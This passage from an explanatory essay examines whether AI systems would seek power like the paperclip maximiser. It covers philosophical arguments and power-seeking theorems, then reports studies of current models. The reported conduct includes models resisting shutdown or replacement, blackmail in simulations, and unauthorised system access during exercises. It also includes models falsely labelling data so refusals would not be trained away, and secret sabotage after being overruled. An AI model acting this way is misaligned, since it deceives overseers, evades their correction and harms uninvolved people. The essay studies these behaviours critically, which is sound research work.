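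An AI that wants reward on the current episode is safer than a paperclip maximiser in at least two ways. First, it would have to finish taking over before the episode ended. This leaves it little time if an episode is one short task, but much more if it regards its whole deployment as a single episode. Second, it may reveal its motive in a test. Developers could put it in an isolated container and truthfully offer it control of its own training. An AI that cared only about the current reward would in theory set the reward to its maximum, even if it knew that the company would then refuse to release it.

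In practice the AI might not believe the offer. Developers who respond to a failed test by training the AI until it passes may teach it to distrust such offers, or end up with an AI that wants to stay deployed. That AI would have a reason to pass every test. It would share the paperclip maximiser's interest in surviving and in hiding what it wants, even though it would not care about paperclips.

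### Does the goal have to be exactly right?

A universe full of paperclips is worthless by almost anyone's standards. Yudkowsky has made the bolder claim that a goal very close to human values could turn out nearly as badly. If an AI understood everything people value except their dislike of boredom, it might fill the future with one perfect experience repeated for ever. If it missed only the value people place on consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody feels anything.

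The claim depends on the idea that two goals can lead to the same actions in everyday life but very different ones when pursued to extremes. In an essay that predates his discussion of human-like motives, Carlsmith uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Several train lines in the San Francisco area share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so a passenger going that far can take any of them. After that, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Likewise, stealing from the poor is wrong under different moral theories, but a superintelligence that pursued one of them to its limit might create a world that followers of the others would hate.

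Carlsmith replies that this argument, if it works, applies to people too. Some of his friends see nothing wrong with endless repeated bliss, or with living in a pleasant illusion, which would make them paperclip maximisers by Yudkowsky's standard. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure would be paperclip maximisers to each other. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, and not even themselves after reading a book that changed them a little.

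He thinks many people would do far better than paperclips. Human values might converge if everyone reflected for long enough, but he calls this a convenient hypothesis that needs a defence. People's selfish desires might also eventually be satisfied, leaving room for more generous ones. He asks why, in that case, developers couldn't build AIs whose desires can be satisfied too.

In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. He grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI would ruin the future if it reshaped all of it to suit a slightly wrong goal. But he denies that developers need to build such an AI. They could aim for one that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and its motives could be somewhat wrong without making it dangerous.

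He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in a few odd cases. To be safe, the AI only has to recognise and reject the dishonest ways of gaining power that actually come up. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats reliably even if its concept of a cat is not quite the human one. Searching for the most cat-like image possible would be far more likely to expose flaws in that concept, because the search would favour any image that exploited them.

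The worry is that a capable AI with an ambitious assignment will find a way around its scruples. If it refuses to lie, it may find a plan that requires no lies. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, and that it gets worse the more routes to power the AI has. His hope therefore depends partly on people blocking most of those routes, which they are more likely to manage with the first powerful AIs than with a superintelligence.

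Thorstad also thinks the size of the error matters. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, it would have to give far too little weight to people losing control, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed their loss. He finds no example of a goal going wrong in training by nearly that much. But many of the known examples involve very simple systems, such as the agent with the keys, which could not have threatened humanity whatever their goals.

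### Is the story really about AI?

In Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (October 2026), Erik J. Larson argues that thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about human intuitions and fears. He compares them with a story by the philosopher Leibniz, who imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking inside would see parts pushing against each other, but nothing that explained a perception. Larson observes that philosophers of mind rely unusually heavily on thought experiments, partly because observation alone can hardly settle their field's central problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) takes a similar view of stories in which AIs develop a will to survive, seize resources and manipulate people.

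Larson's argument is a reasonable caution against treating the story as evidence of what training will produce. But the comparison with Leibniz is limited, because Leibniz was asking about consciousness, which nobody can observe from outside, whereas the paperclip maximiser is dangerous because of what it does. People can check whether an AI resists being switched off or tries to get more computing power. The story's premises could still be true even if fear explains why it spread.

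In a 2017 essay, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's version of the example, in which an AI that picks strawberries ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that the AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether it should be doing this at all. He thought that companies lack it too, and that technology executives found the scenario plausible because the AI resembled their own companies, which pursue growth single-mindedly and try to destroy their competitors.

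The comparison with companies best illustrates outer misalignment. Profit is a measurable stand-in for being useful to people, and a company can increase it by polluting a river. If anything, this makes the paperclip story more believable, since companies full of decent people already do harm by pursuing profit. But a company needs employees and customers, who can refuse to cooperate, and a government can fine it or break it up. A superintelligence that ran its own mines and factories would not need anyone's cooperation, and it might be able to stop a government from interfering.

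## Would AIs with almost any goal seek power?

The paperclip maximiser is a warning about AI in general only if AIs with very different goals would also seek power. Nobody knows what goals future AIs will have, so several researchers have asked what an agent with a randomly chosen goal would do.

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single final outcome, such as shutdown, and the second lets the agent pick any one of 99 other outcomes. If every ranking of the 100 outcomes is equally likely, each has a 1% chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent will choose the second door with probability 99%. In general, an agent choosing between a set of k outcomes and a separate set of m outcomes takes the set of k with probability k/(k + m).

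The larger set is more likely to contain what this agent wants, but the agent does not value freedom of choice for its own sake. The larger set has this advantage only if the 99 outcomes differ in ways that matter to the agent. If they differed only in the position of a speck of dust, an agent that didn't care about dust would in effect face two outcomes, and it would be equally likely to prefer either one.

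### The theorem about optimal policies

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019; conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a much more general result. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, like the positions in a board game. In each state it picks an action that takes it to another state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent follows an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

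Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it, they take the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state s:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and cannot change it. The factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move permanently to one neighbour has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

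There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most reward functions" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, an agent might be able to end up in shutdown, a workshop or a library, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. There are six ways to assign these rewards. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the agent does better by staying on. "Most" reward functions favour an option if, whatever the starting rewards, at least as many shuffles favour it as favour the alternative.

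The main theorem concerns a perfectly patient agent, which maximises its average reward over unlimited time, so only where it ends up matters. If relabelling some states would make one set of possible end points part of a larger set, then under most reward functions the agent does better by ending up in the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so these agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, whereas survival leaves thousands of possible end points. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's real scoring system.

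Whether an agent tends to seek power depends partly on how much it values future rewards. If its discount rate, γ, is 0, it cares only about the next state, so the number of options after that makes no difference. Turner and colleagues also have results for every discount rate, but these require symmetries that few environments have.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. It acknowledges that there is no formal understanding yet of when power-seeking policies disempower anyone else. Keeping options open can also lead an agent to avoid damage. By the paper's reasoning, a robot crossing a room would tend not to smash a vase straight away, because breaking it would leave the robot fewer options.

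The proof also assumes that the agent is optimal and can observe its whole environment. It counts every shuffle equally, though real designers do not pick reward functions by shuffling numbers. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that even designers who try to specify a good reward may find it hard to avoid one that encourages harmful power-seeking.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that similar tendencies appear in many kinds of decision-maker, provided that changing the decision-maker's target can redirect its choices. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post presenting his original result, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives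 an unrealistic picture of what reward does, since a trained AI need not be trying to maximise reward.

### Power without rewards

Tarsney wanted a result that did not depend on rewards. His agent faces a decision tree whose branches are choices and chance events. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power at a point in the tree when the set of lotteries it can still obtain is larger.

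The agent's utility function scores each outcome between 0 and 1, and Tarsney calls the function random if it meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave the function just as likely as before. Every region of possible utility functions must have a nonzero probability. And the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others.

A ranking of positions in the tree is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets the three conditions. Tarsney then tries four ways of defining "a larger set of lotteries" precisely.

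| Position A gives more power than B if | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and others besides | more likely to choose A |
| all of B's lotteries lie strictly inside A's set, so that A leaves room to improve on them in every direction | certain to choose A (probability 1) |
| A would offer all of B's lotteries and others if some outcomes swapped places | at least as likely to choose A |
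| B's lotteries would lie strictly inside A's set if some outcomes swapped places | more likely to choose A |

The simplest of these definitions supports a good argument for survival. If an agent is destroyed, only one lottery remains, which is whatever will happen without it. If it survives, it can usually get much the same lottery by doing nothing, and it has others to choose from. Unlike the argument about Pac-Man, this argument does not depend on counting states. A similar argument applies to information, because an agent that learns something without giving anything up can always ignore it. The case for money or computing power is weaker, since it assumes that they help with any goal. Tarsney also concedes that real choices rarely expand an agent's options without closing off others.

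For those choices, he proves that no ranking of all positions by power can always predict which one a random agent will probably choose. Take ten outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely. In position B, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, and the other nine get 1/12 each. An agent that is easy to please might give nine outcomes a utility of 1 and the tenth a utility of 0. It prefers A, where its expected utility is 1, to B, where it is 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might give one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0. It prefers B, where it gets 1/4, to A, where it gets 1/9. Tarsney's conditions allow nearly all random agents to be easy to please, or nearly all to be hard to please, so any ranking that puts one position above the other will be wrong for some distribution of goals.

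A paperclip maximiser that values every paperclip equally is very hard to satisfy, because nearly every possible future contains only a tiny fraction of the paperclips that could have been made. An AI that wants just a million paperclips is easy to satisfy. If we know only that an AI's goal is random, we cannot tell which of these two it resembles.

The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Nothing could serve an agent's goal better, whatever that goal is. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most agents would want it unless they already expected to do very well or would lose a great deal by trying to get it. The reasoning supports only weak predictions in a world with many strong competitors, where no agent can hope for such power and pursuing it is dangerous.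 Like Bostrom's argument for unlimited expansion, it is strongest when a single AI has no rivals.

Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would gamble on winning such power, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose that complying leads to one outcome and a failed attempt to another, and that their utilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose also that success lets the agent choose from so many outcomes that the best is worth about 1. The agent then makes the attempt with probability (1 + p)/2, where p is its chance of success. Even if p is 1%, that probability is 50.5%.

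Nearly all of that figure comes from the random draw, which makes the agent as likely to prefer failure to compliance as the reverse. If training instead produced an AI that valued compliance at 0.9 and failure at 0, it would try only if its chance of success were above 90%.

### Random desires and small biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses a random draw to argue for nearly the opposite conclusion. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, with a randomly drawn score for every possible "world", meaning a complete way for things to turn out, including what Sia does. The scores are independent of one another and spread symmetrically around the same average. Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two courses of action, even if one is taking over the world and the other is dancing the Macarena.

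Some patterns do appear when Sia has three or more options, or makes several decisions in a row. Gallow finds three.

Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. When an action has many possible results, its expected score is an average over them, so it tends to be middling. An action with one certain result is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. In Gallow's example with three actions, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

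Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. It will keep them unless the world in which it changes them scores higher than both worlds in which it keeps them. If all three scores come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times out of three.

Finally, as in the example of the two doors, Sia tends to make choices that lead to more choices. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. If there are a hundred prizes, the first is Sia's favourite only 1% of the time, so Sia will almost certainly wait.

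Gallow therefore accepts that an agent with a random goal will tend to keep its options open, but denies that this amounts to a drive for survival or power. Suppose Sia can either accept a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, it is more likely to play, because playing can lead to further choices. Getting rid of humanity might leave Sia with fewer choices, since people constantly force decisions on an agent. An action can also be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

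A reader commenting on *Instrumental Convergence?*, an online draft of Gallow's paper, objects that none of his models includes an action that puts an agent in a better position for later, such as gaining resources or improving technology. The reader suggests a model with a million time steps, where a thousand numbers describe the world and the agent can increase its control over them. For the vast majority of random goals, the agent would do better by gaining control early and using it later.

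This seems right, and it shows why Gallow's comparison of two courses of action proves less than it appears to. If 99 of Sia's 100 possible plans begin with gathering resources, Sia will very probably start that way, even though it is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans. Gallow's own game with the prizes works the same way. But a critic has to assume in the model that resources are useful, and in the real world gathering them may take a lot of effort or be dangerous.

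Gallow responded to his critics by asking which probability distribution over desires they would use instead of his. The question is fair, but his own distribution is strange. Sia's scores for different worlds are independent, so you could learn that Sia loves one world and still know nothing about how it would feel about the same world with one more paperclip. Every familiar goal, including making paperclips, has some pattern. Gallow's distribution nearly guarantees that Sia's desires have none, although he presents it as a way of representing ignorance about them.

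Gallow keeps only one of the goals on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, challenges that one too, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals.

### How much power would an agent pursue?

Thorstad thinks that people who worry about power-seeking AI often fail to distinguish between three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would seek power. The strongest, and the only one that supports the prediction of catastrophe, is that many would seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

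People don't do everything they can to get what would help them achieve their goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, and he hopes to receive his salary every month. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, Gallow says that becoming a billionaire would help him but would take more time than he thinks the wealth is worth. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that even the weakest claim, that power would promote many goals, needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

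Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues to defend the strongest claim.

Tarsney first points out that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. This explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but does not show that an AI would try. Power, in the sense of being in the best position to achieve one's goals, also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. An agent could seek it in order to benefit humanity or save the whales. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza without having to fight for it.

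One reply to this objection is that if people would shut down an AI whenever they disliked what it was doing, an AI determined to stay on might decide that it had to disempower them. Thorstad accepts that this would support the strongest claim if AIs saw disempowering humanity as necessary to avoid shutdown. But the theorem does not show that they would see it that way, and an AI that could stay on by being useful might not need to disempower anyone.

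His next objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave. Each state is some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem's logic implies that most reward functions favour going there. Developers could then make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which nobody believes. A natural response is that a clever agent would see these states as much the same. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and the argument that it would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

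The Dreamland objection damages the attempt to extend the paperclip argument to other goals by counting, but it does not harm the original argument, which does not rely on counting. A paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland because there are no paperclips inside, and it would avoid shutdown for the same reason.

Thorstad's remaining objection is to the shuffling. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and a decent person might value these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers, and in 18 of them the best option is a crime. That doesn't mean a decent person had a three-in-four chance of turning out a criminal, and adding more possible crimes to the list wouldn't make crime more likely. Neither a person's upbringing nor an AI's training sets values by shuffling them.

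This seems to be a decisive objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Thorstad goes further and expects a superintelligent AI with fairly good training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. That claim is less certain, because it depends on the AI's motives as well as its understanding.

### An argument that needs no random goal

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) avoids choosing a distribution over goals by considering one goal at a time. An AI that people can override risks losing whatever it is trying to achieve. If people will intervene with probability q, and intervention would reduce how much of its goal the AI achieves by L, then the AI's expected loss from their veto is q × L. This loss is more than zero whether the goal is paperclips, staples or digits of pi, so the AI has something to gain from weakening the veto.

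The argument applies only to an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no chance that people might correct its mistakes. An AI that was unsure of its goal could have good reason to let people keep their veto. The argument also requires that the AI's goal not depend on the people who hold the veto being alive and well. But Clark argues that an AI's concern for human welfare would not fully protect people. Killing everyone would defeat that AI's goal, but it might still manipulate the few people able to override it, because the harm to them could be small compared with the welfare of billions.

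Clark concedes Gallow's point that showing an AI has some incentive to seek power, without showing how strong the incentive is, doesn't predict that the AI will seek it. If every way of weakening the veto would hinder the AI's goals more than help them, the AI will leave the veto in place. The argument therefore gives solid support to the claim that power would help AIs achieve their goals, and some support to the claim that they would pursue it, but it cannot show that they would pursue it to the point of catastrophe.

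*Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to expect the magnitude to be large. If even one of an AI's many preferences is open-ended, the AI could always use more resources and would rather not share the universe with anyone. By contrast, one of Gallow's examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and conquering the world first would delay the delivery. But even if an AI has one insatiable preference, its other preferences might still restrain it, just as a person with an unlimited appetite for money can care enough about other people not to rob a bank.

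### When training supplies the goal

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend the theorem to AIs whose goals come from training. They consider all the goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour in training, and assume it acquires one of them at random. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. Either the goal of getting the coin or the goal of reaching the end of the level would have produced the same behaviour. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

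Their proof starts with one of these goals that would lead the agent to accept shutdown in a situation it has never met. Under that goal, shutdown must have a higher reward than any state the agent could keep returning to. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states creates a new goal. The new goal fits the agent's training just as well, because the agent visited neither shutdown nor that state in training, but the agent would now stay on to keep collecting the high reward. If there are n such states, each goal that leads to shutdown has n counterparts that lead the agent to stay on, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With 99 states this gives 99%, as in the example of the two doors.

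Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and is patient, that the new situation offers no way back to any state it saw in training, and that rewards are never negative. The last condition matters because an agent that expected only negative rewards might prefer shutdown. Their most doubtful assumption is that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. Most of these goals assign arbitrary values to states the agent has never seen. The CoinRun agent instead learned to run to the end of the level, a wrong but simple goal that followed a pattern in its training.

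An AI that had learned to accept shutdown might also accept it in new situations, while one that had learned to finish its tasks no matter what might treat shutdown as an obstacle. The outcome depends on what the AI did in training and how it generalises, so we cannot predict it by counting how many possible goals would lead an AI to seek power.

Training could make an AI more or less likely to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an AI that wanted power and behaved well only as an act would earn high rewards, which could reinforce its desire for power. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), expects strategic AIs with problematic goals to seek power by default, but allows that preventing this may not be very hard if developers actively try. Many humans evolved a desire for power, but no one was guiding evolution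 to prevent it.

The random-goal results therefore provide no usable estimate of how many trained AIs would seek power, and the claim that AIs with almost any goal would seek enough of it to disempower humanity remains unproven. The paperclip argument doesn't need such a broad claim. It applies to any AI that can always use more resources, gives little weight to people keeping control, and has a good enough chance of winning, whether it wants paperclips, squiggles or digits of pi, but not to an AI that wants only to deliver the milk. Even if dangerous goals are fairly uncommon, that is only limited reassurance. Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is already more than enough to worry about.

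## Do today's AI systems behave like paperclip maximisers?

Mostly they don't. Language models sometimes lie, break rules or resist shutdown to finish a task, but researchers have not shown that any of them pursues a single goal of its own across conversations.

A model might act like a paperclip maximiser for several reasons. It may have a lasting goal, acquired in training, that it brings to every task. It may be responding to its prompt, the text that sets up the task, which often supplies a goal and hints at how to reach it. Or it may be playing a part, as a novelist does when writing a murderer's lines. A lasting goal should persist when the prompt is reworded, so the most useful experiments keep the situation the same and vary only the wording.

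### Does reinforcement learning make models seek power?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate good answers and then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results. This last stage looks the most likely to produce a maximiser, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns the reward. In early 2025, Yufei He and colleagues built a test called InstrumentalEval to find out whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. The models they tested have since been replaced, but other researchers still use the test.

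Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave it to OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released copies saved at many points in its training. This let them follow one model through 16 stages instead of comparing different models. Before reinforcement learning, the share of answers that showed signs of instrumental goals was 25% after the model had learned to imitate answers and 38% after it had learned to prefer better ones. The share peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. In a version with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 36% after the imitation stage to 22% at the end.

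This reinforcement learning rewards answers that software can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this gives a model little incentive to gather resources or avoid shutdown. Training an agent to run a business might have a different effect.

The numbers are rough, since a single task changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points and the two language models that judged the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak. The model also only had to write what it would do, and some prompts came close to asking for a secret plan. One told it to explain how it would handle sceptics at a climate conference, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that replies with a secret plan may just be doing what the user asked.

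### Shortcuts at work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to remove such hints. They built seven realistic office tasks for AI agents that type commands into a computer. In one, the agent has to stop a company's cloud services from being slowed down when their budget runs short. It can scale the services back and request an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. In another, it has to save a training run that the company is about to end to cut costs, which it could do by disabling the shutdown controls. Software checked what each agent had done.

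Each of ten models did every task 24 times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those. The two Gemini models took it in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models.

Blocking the honest route had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This is fairly pure instrumental behaviour, since the agents broke the rules more often when nothing else would finish the task. But the task came from the prompt, and the figures imply that the agents did not take the shortcut in more than 70% of the runs where they had no honest way to succeed. A paperclip maximiser would seek extra resources and protection from shutdown even when the honest route was open.

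### Self-preservation or loyalty to a role?

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether an organisation should replace its AI with one that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model considered 1,000 such cases twice, once as the AI already in use and once as the proposed replacement. A model showed bias if, given the same figures, it advised keeping the old AI when cast as the old AI and switching when cast as the new one.

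Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. Biased models often brought up the cost and risk of switching when they were the AI in use, but dismissed both when they were the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new AI was less than two percentage points better, which made the difference easiest to explain away. More reasoning usually reduced the bias. For example, the rate was 77% for a version of Qwen3-30B that answers directly and 33% for a version that reasons first.

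Migliarini and colleagues connect this bias with the instrumental goal of survival, but role-playing explains it at least as well. The same model produces arguments for keeping the old AI or for getting rid of it, depending on which AI the prompt tells it to play, and that role lasts for only one conversation.

The bias could still do harm. If a company asks the AI it uses whether to replace that AI, a model playing the role of the current system could give the same bad advice as a model that wanted to survive.

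### How much harm will a model do for its goal?

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described simulations set in an invented company in which AI models blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's model misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. The blackmail became famous, but how often it occurred in the simulations does not explain why a model chooses it.

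*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) reduced such cases to a choice between losing a goal and doing harm. It combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts. The goals ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths. The harms ranged from making someone wait ten minutes for non-urgent help to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving a person to die. The study used one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is well behind the best current systems.

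The model first compared goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal an importance score G and each harm a severity score H. It then answered each conflict with a single letter, one for doing the harm and the other for giving up the goal. Its leaning towards harm, D, is the logarithm of the odds that it would pick the harmful letter. This roughly followed a simple rule, in which α and the two βs are constants fitted to the data:

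D ≈ α + β₁G − β₂H

The rule explained 56% of the variation in conflicts that Jaipersaud and Creager had not used to fit it. Importance alone explained 23%, and severity alone 30%.

For a paperclip maximiser, β₂ would be zero unless the harm affected the number of paperclips. The Qwen model did weigh the harm against the goal, but its trade-offs were still alarming. When it chose a letter and then acted on the choice through a software tool, it did the harm nearly every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts and almost never in 62. Some of the harmful choices may be defensible, since the conflicts include using a colleague's name on a scheduling message to save a hundred lives.

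The experimenters also inserted a letter into the conversation as though the model had chosen it. The model then carried out the harmful action about 98% of the time after the letter for harm, but only about 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. It usually continued with whichever choice was inserted, whereas a model with a firm goal of its own should have reconsidered a choice it hadn't made.

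The way the model met a conflict also mattered a great deal. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into fictional stories and simulated mailboxes:

| What the model had to do | Rate of harmful choices or actions |
|---|---|
| Pick one of two letters | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Act by calling a software tool | 73.8% |
| Work in a mailbox, with the harmful option spelled out | 45.3% |
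| Work in a mailbox and infer the harmful option from open messages | 25.4% |
| Find the relevant messages as well | 2.8% |

The 2.8% rate of harm is much less reassuring than it looks, because in 84% of those runs the model neither did the harm nor refused. It reached a decision in only about 16% of runs, and chose harm in about 17.5% of those (0.16 × 0.175 = 0.028). A more capable agent would find the messages more often, so it could do more harm without being any more willing to.

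### Recklessness outside the laboratory

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had given it to them. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their assigned task recklessly and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond the exercise or had tried to hide what they had done, and in some cases a model tried to stop. The incidents resemble the factory manager example in *Superintelligence*, because an ordinary assignment led to harm to uninvolved people. But nothing suggests that the models would have sought anything more from those systems once the exercise was over.

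Anthropic replayed part of one run with a reminder to stay within the limits of the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. It never stopped without one. A determined maximiser would have ignored the reminder, except as a reason to be more careful. The reminder seems to have influenced this model for a while, until its own recent work had more influence. That is a different fault from a maximiser's, but it is still dangerous.

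In a simulation based on the same incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These are Anthropic's findings about its own products, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems.

Training tasks with exploitable flaws could encourage this sort of behaviour, because a model that is rewarded for cheating learns to cheat. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing tasks that reward misbehaviour, but it could not trace the models' biased reasoning to a single cause. The biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training continued. Adding training aimed specifically at good behaviour reduced it.

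### Goals that nobody assigned

An experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) is harder to explain by prompts and roles. The researchers asked AI models to label conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an order on ethical grounds, such as helping with mass surveillance. The models had to record whether Claude had followed its instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The prompt added that developers would use conversations labelled non-compliant to train future models not to behave that way.

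Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 74% of the time. When the prompt instead said that developers would train models not to behave like the *compliant* examples, these rates dropped to 17% and 3%, although the conversations and the correct label were the same. In some of their written reasoning, the models acknowledged that Claude had refused, then chose the false label to keep the refusal from being trained away.

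Nobody had told these models to protect anything. They appear to have acquired values in training and used false labels to preserve those values in later models. This is close to Bostrom's prediction that an agent will try to keep its present goal, although the model doing the labelling was sometimes protecting a different model.

The models' values are very different from a paperclip maximiser's, since many people also object to mass surveillance. Those values also didn't override everything else. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate of false labels to 7%, mainly because the model usually stopped giving a usable label. When Lynch and colleagues offered an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, though they still gave false labels between 4% and 27% of the time. A system whose only goal was to protect refusals would have had little reason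 to decline when a false label could serve that goal.

Models from other companies gave far fewer false labels, for example 11% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Lynch and colleagues had picked conversations about values that Claude models tend to defend, so other models might have given more false labels on other topics.

In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an AI experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Role-playing is a more plausible explanation here because, according to the project's files, Gemini had already objected to the experiment and its manager had overruled it. Gemini also remarked in 12 of the runs that it might be in a test. Of the eleven other models that faced the same scenario, only one intervened secretly, in a single run. The researchers looked for situations that bring out bad behaviour, so these rates don't estimate how models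 behave in ordinary use.

### Looking inside a model

Behaviour alone cannot rule out a hidden goal, since an AI that has one but is too weak to take over has good reason to behave well. Reading an AI's goals from its internal workings would give better evidence.

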